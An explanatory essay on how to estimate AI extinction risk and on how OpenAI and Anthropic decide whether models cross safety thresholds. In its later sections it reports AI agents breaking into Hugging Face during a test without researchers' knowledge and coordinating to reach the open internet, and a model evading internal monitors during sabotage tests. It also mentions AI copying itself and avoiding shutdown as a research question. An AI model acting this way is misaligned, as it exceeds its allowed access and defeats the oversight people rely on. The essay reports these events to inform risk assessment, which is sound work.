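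A car insurer can base its estimates on records of thousands of similar drivers, a set of past cases that forecasters call a reference class. Political events are harder to estimate this way, but Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations or countries leaving international agreements. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

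Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, answers that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on one when they decide what to do. Hickman works at Metaculus and used to work at the Forecasting Research Institute. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A minister who only wants to minimise expected losses should accept the measure if she thinks the disaster is more than 0.2% likely, and reject it if she thinks the disaster is less likely than that. Either decision therefore implies a judgement about whether the risk is above 0.2%.

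Hickman accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of calling the risk "negligible". This is slightly unfair, since they write only that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible. But they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a comparison of two probabilities. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

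They also scoff at Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for calling herself a techno-optimist when her estimate was 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which would put the limit at roughly 0.015%.

Hickman also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus community gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some published articles said it wouldn't happen. The invasion began on 24 February. The example makes a good case for numerical forecasts, but it is a weak analogy for an AI catastrophe, because there have been many invasions and no extinctions caused by AI. The lack of past cases is a good reason to be very unsure of any estimate, but not to treat the risk as low.

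### No agreed theory

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any that people have seen strike. They have observed thousands of small impacts and use them to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and doesn't help predict whether people could control AGI. The written explanations from the 2022 tournament contained stories about persuasion or competition for resources, but hardly any quantitative models.

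According to Hickman, numbers are useful even without a theory because they show where people disagree. In her example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would be more worried if a cyberattack that used AI shut down the American power grid for a day. The optimist gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of a catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The pessimist gives it an 80% chance and would raise his only to 10.2%, because he already expects the attack.

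The optimist's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which alone is ten times the optimist's total of one in a million. Hickman describes the change as tenfold, so she may have meant to raise the estimate to one in 100,000, which would be consistent. The slip supports Hickman's argument, since nobody could have found it if the optimist had said "extremely unlikely" and "still very unlikely".

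This benefit depends on people publishing their reasoning with the number. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for doing so and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only averages. Ignoring them goes too far, since a survey does show that many researchers take the risk seriously. But a government can't tell from the median which assumption to argue about.

The median estimate also isn't enough to decide what to do. It rose from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 editions of AI Impacts' survey. In 2024, 34% of researchers said faster development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% said slower development would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most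 advanced AI.

### No way to check calibration

A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory can still ask people to trust her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions wouldn't help, because a forecaster can greatly exaggerate small risks without noticeably hurting her scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event.

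The exact forecaster should score better, but the difference is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, he would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

However, these figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance outweighs the difference in their scores. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. Roughly 100,000 questions are then enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them concern such events. The cautious forecaster expects ten of these events to happen, but only about five do. Anyone who asked only about events this unlikely could therefore detect her overestimates with about 1,000 questions.

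It is possible to test whether someone exaggerates small risks in general. The strongest part of the critique is that no test can show that skill at estimating other small risks carries over to extinction, because extinction happens once or never.

Hickman replies that near-term questions can test the reasoning behind a long-term forecast. She argues that we should be less willing to believe people who dismiss AI as hype if they are repeatedly surprised by how fast it improves. This is sensible for the part of the forecast that concerns AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, though, people's short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk, so the results so far give little reason to trust either optimists or pessimists more.

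Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention that the estimates could also be too low for other reasons, but don't discuss those reasons because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a defensible view about politics, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether 3% is too high or too low.

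The critics have a better point about copying, since people with little evidence may start from a published median and barely move from it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of human researchers in 2023 had answered between 0% and 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements, and treating them as 241 more estimates of 10% would mostly mean counting the same human opinions again.

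### What divides optimists from pessimists

In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute had the two sides work together to look for the source of their disagreement. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, found through the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. It chose both groups because they disagreed strongly, so their medians don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general.

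Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts.

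The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

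The Forecasting Research Institute attributed part of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

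The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds. Each side could expect the answers to move the other side closer to its own view. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to this question would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. Faster economic growth and most improvements in AI's abilities would narrow the gap less.

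One commenter thought the sceptics' refusal to change their minds counted against the concerned group's case, because people with good forecasting records had heard it at length. This is some evidence against the case, but superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress in the 2022 tournament. The sceptics have since received some of the real-world evidence they asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test without its researchers' knowledge, and Insider.gr reports that hundreds of the agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The panel gave its estimates a few weeks or months before this disclosure, so its next estimates may show whether such incidents change forecasters' minds.

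### Ranges instead of a single number

Someone who can't choose between 0.12% and 20% could report the whole range and decline to say which part of it is likelier. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. Reporting the range is more honest than inventing a figure in the middle, and it may be enough for a decision. If a cheap safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.05%, every number in the range supports it. If another measure is worthwhile only above 5%, the range doesn't settle whether to adopt it, but more research might. A doctoral researcher quoted on Marcus's blog recommends working out these decision thresholds before estimating the risk.

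Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that work across a range of estimates, and Hickman reasonably asks which range. A forecaster who gives a range of 0 to 100% can never be wrong, and the usual scoring rules can't penalise her for giving such a wide range.

### Breaking the risk into steps

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 split a disaster into smaller failures, such as a broken pipe and a backup system that doesn't start. The engineers estimated the probability of each failure and combined the probabilities.

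The table does this for AI with invented numbers. Its steps come from the four main points on which the institute's participants disagreed, and each probability assumes the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI far exceeds people in all relevant areas | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| It develops goals that could lead to human extinction | 20% | 30% | 40% |
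| Society fails to respond adequately | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The AI manages to kill everyone | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| All four | 0.8% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The columns differ by only ten points at each step, and few people could defend choosing 30% over 40% for any of them. But the highest result is more than eight times the lowest. The advantage of separate steps is that two people with totals of 0.8% and 7.2% can see which ones they disagree about.

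The result also depends on which steps the forecaster chooses. The concerned group began its summary of its own case by claiming that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If four things must go right and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of survival is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the probability of catastrophe is 59%. Someone who gets a 2.9% chance of catastrophe from one chain and 59% from the other has made inconsistent estimates, and building both chains is a good way to find the inconsistency.

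In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates combines steps with wide uncertainty about each and gets a best estimate of about 1.6%. He warns that averages are misleading here because a few combinations of high values pull them up. For example, someone torn equally between the three columns above has an average of 3.6%, which is higher than the middle column. But 3.6% is still the right number for her to use if she has to bet on whether the catastrophe will happen.

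Jackson and colleagues explain that the engineers' method fits AI badly because it requires people to list in advance the ways a system can fail. That is feasible for a reactor, but a general-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed, and the error may not be visible in its output. In one framework they review, assessors therefore report broad bands of risk and write down their assumptions.

### Scenarios without probabilities

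Planners can also use scenarios without giving them probabilities, as the International AI Safety Report 2026 does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends such scenarios for governments and points out that defence planners prepare for a crisis without first agreeing how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and for which no good plan exists.

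Planners need to decide what would make them reconsider their plans, rather than settle on a probability. The same review suggests that governments assuming AGI is far off should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. By April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt thought AI could often do very large software tasks if the results were easy to check, so the first condition may already have been met. A government could act on that without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

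Planning with scenarios still relies on implicit probabilities. A ministry with money for three plans has to leave out a fourth, and calling a scenario "plausible" is a judgement about its probability. The method works best for cheap preparations that would be useful in several scenarios, such as a plan for shutting down a large data centre. It is much less useful for deciding whether to stop developing AI, because stopping would mean giving up so much that the decision depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

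## Safety thresholds that require a yes or no

OpenAI and Anthropic have written safety policies under which their duties depend on what their AI can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks, until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI says it kept only two levels so that each would correspond to specific commitments. Its staff may think a model is 40% likely to be Critical, but they still have to decide whether the duties apply.

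### Astra's 25 days

OpenAI faced this decision with Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

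"Cannot rule out" means that a probability is above some minimum. If OpenAI rules out anything below 5%, the phrase means a chance of at least 5%, and it is as true at 6% as at 95%. "Likely" would have meant more than half. OpenAI didn't state its cut-off, so readers couldn't tell what probability it had in mind. The phrase can also reflect poor testing, since a company that has tested nothing can't rule anything out. OpenAI added that Astra had performed strongly in its first tests, which suggests a probability well above the minimum.

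The choice of phrase determines whether duties apply when a company is unsure that a model is Critical. A 30% chance is enough if the duties apply until the company can rule that out, but not if they apply only once the company concludes that the model is Critical. The framework refers to a model that "reaches" the level, but OpenAI acted before it had decided that Astra had reached it.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Some of that summer's delays came from an incident that didn't involve Astra. OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks because its agents had broken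 into Hugging Face.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without hedging, making it the company's first model at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

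By then OpenAI had most of its internal safeguards in place, so the designation mainly affected the release. OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, then began the wider rollout two days later.

The designation also required a second yes-or-no decision, on whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI decided that they were. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had further filters to catch some of the rest. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors, one of the safeguards, when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of the chance that the protections would fail.

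### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to cross it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to double the pace of improvement, so that Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at its "baseline" pace. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

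The second route covers the possibility that AI greatly speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself. Anthropic's argument had left this out, as METR objected in its May review of an earlier risk report.

Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was below a factor of 2, and in September that it was 1.5 or more, but did not declare the threshold crossed either time. On 2 November it wrote in its investor prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

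METR published its investigation three days later. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in his response, which ETV Bharat reproduces, that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy.

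On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its new model, Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

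Anthropic could do this because its policy applies when it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. There is a good reason to include expectations. If the pace of progress doubles overnight, then six months later the past year's progress is only 1.5 times normal, because half of that year was at the old pace. Someone who waits for a full year of doubled progress will recognise the change a year late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had failed to recognise a significant past acceleration until after it had happened.

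But "expect" is as vague here as in Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, since nobody outside the company knows whether it means 51% or 90%. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public report. Outsiders could at least use published figures to argue about Cotra's claim, but they can't check Anthropic's own "yes".

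It also isn't clear what that "yes" has triggered. The policy describes a state called "eyes on everything", in which Anthropic would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats from its own staff and from the AI systems themselves. Anthropic also promises ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether models behave as intended. After crossing the threshold, Anthropic told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports, whereas OpenAI had acted on a weaker statement within a day.

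### How "not crossed" can be the best answer and still be wrong

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the increase in pace. If that is right and the pace has doubled, AI alone sped it up by a factor of 1.8, or about 1.7 using METR's benchmark figure of 1.9 for the total speed-up. Both are below the threshold of 2, but METR's range for the total is 1.3 to 3, so the factor due to AI could be below or above 2.

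The answer also depends on the baseline used to measure doubling. Zinner reports that the policy compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. If 20% of METR's increase came from other causes, today's pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace. The actual pace, which is twice the old one, would then be about 1.67 times the pace without AI.

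The table compares three ways to read "double". The last column assumes that METR's range of "1.3 to 3" has an 80% chance of containing the true speed-up, that overestimating and underestimating by a given factor are equally likely, and that AI's share is exactly 80%.

| What has to reach 2 | METR's central estimate | Total speed-up needed | Chance of having crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pace, compared with the old pace | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
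| AI's part alone, compared with the old pace | 1.8 | 2.25 | 36% |
| Total pace, compared with today's pace without AI | 1.67 | 2.67 | 19% |

On the second reading, someone who has to give one answer should say "not crossed", with a 36% chance of being wrong. On the third reading, which is the closest to the policy, the chance of being wrong is still nearly one in five. Different assumptions would change these percentages, and Anthropic could reasonably reach others using the data it kept private.

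METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". If ten researchers each put the chance of a crossing at 40%, all ten will lean towards "not crossed", and someone who hears only which way they lean could easily think that the question is settled.

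More data from Anthropic might not settle the question. METR had access to most of what it asked for, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

Toby Ord disputes the total. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that after allowing for this the test scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. If he is right, Anthropic was well below the threshold on all three readings. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Ord's objection is therefore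 a good reason to distrust the published figure, but we can't judge from it what the redacted evidence would support.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A company doesn't need to think that a model is probably dangerous before it takes precautions. Suppose there is a probability *p* of some harm if the company does nothing, and the harm would cost *L*. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of *pL*. A precaution that would prevent the harm costs *C*, whether or not the harm was coming. The company should therefore act when *C* is less than *pL*, which means when

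*p* > *C*/*L*

If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, *L* is the loss it avoids. Under the same rule, Hickman's minister should accept a safety measure if a disaster is more than 0.2% likely.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is Critical. If the model is Critical and the company continues with weak security, there is a 20% chance of an attack that does $4 billion of damage. The probability of harm is therefore 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, and the expected loss is $80 million. Pausing for a month to improve security would cost $40 million and prevent the attack. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above $40 million/$4 billion, or 1%, so the company should pause, even though it is 90% sure that the model isn't Critical.

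If the company waited until the model was more likely than not to be Critical, it would accept up to a 10% chance of harm, ten times the cut-off. But the same 2% doesn't justify every precaution. Cancelling the model might cost $1 billion, which would be worthwhile only if the harm was more than 25% likely. It therefore makes sense for a company to take cheap, reversible steps when it can't rule out a danger, and to leave expensive ones until it knows more. OpenAI's actions in August broadly followed this pattern.

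Most such pauses will look unnecessary afterwards. In this example, the model turns out not to be Critical nine times in ten. Managers may then be less willing to pause the next time, even though they were right to pause the first time.

The rule's result also depends on whose losses count. If the company would bear only $400 million of the damage and everyone else the remaining $3.6 billion, the company's own expected loss is $8 million, and the $40 million pause isn't worth paying for. This is a strong argument for having someone outside the company set the threshold, or at least check whether the company has been honest about crossing it.

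### Fixed triggers or published probabilities

A fixed trigger is easier to enforce than a probability. If a policy requires encryption for any Critical model, and OpenAI has designated a model as Critical, an employee or a regulator can check whether the company encrypted it. OpenAI can't excuse a failure to encrypt by saying that it was only 55% sure of the designation.

Suppose the duty applied instead whenever the company's own estimate was above 10%. A manager who believes the probability is 30% could report 9% and release the model on time. A strictly proper score wouldn't stop him, because lying adds only (0.30 − 0.09)², or about 0.04, to the Brier score he expects, and he would accept that to avoid a month's delay. Nobody could prove from one case that he had lied, because events given an honest 9% forecast sometimes happen.

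Fixed triggers also let tiny differences have large consequences. A speed-up of 1.97 carries almost the same risk as one of 2.03, but only the second counts as a doubling. A company near the threshold has a reason to choose the measure that keeps it below, and it can also change the rule, since it wrote it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes how Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but had not published the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that in October 2024 it had changed how its levels worked.

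Companies could keep the fixed trigger and publish a probability beside it. The yes or no would decide which duties apply, and the probability would show how close the decision was. Scoring the probabilities would also give the company a track record, which it can't get from a phrase like "cannot rule out". OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" in only 25 days, so a probability published on 7 August for a designation by 1 September would already have a score. A forecast of 60% would have got a Brier score of 0.16, and 10% would have got 0.81. However, OpenAI also decides the outcome, so it could make its own forecasts come true.

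It would be better for outsiders to give the probability. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones. They could publish their probability that Anthropic has crossed each threshold while keeping the evidence behind it confidential. METR would still depend on Anthropic for access, but a series of published probabilities would make it easier to notice if METR's judgements always suited the company.

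No AI company or regulator appears to publish both a yes-or-no decision on a threshold and a numerical probability that the decision is right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest. It discusses Anthropic's thresholds and grades many separate claims about risk, for example calling a severe, hidden form of misbehaviour "very unlikely" in Anthropic's models. But the grades are in words, which readers will interpret as very different probabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risks into tiers and includes a decision on whether to accept them. METR gives a numerical range for Anthropic's speed-up, but says only that crossing the threshold by July was "plausible". McCandlish's promised analysis would be a good place for Anthropic to publish the first numerical probability that a threshold decision is right.
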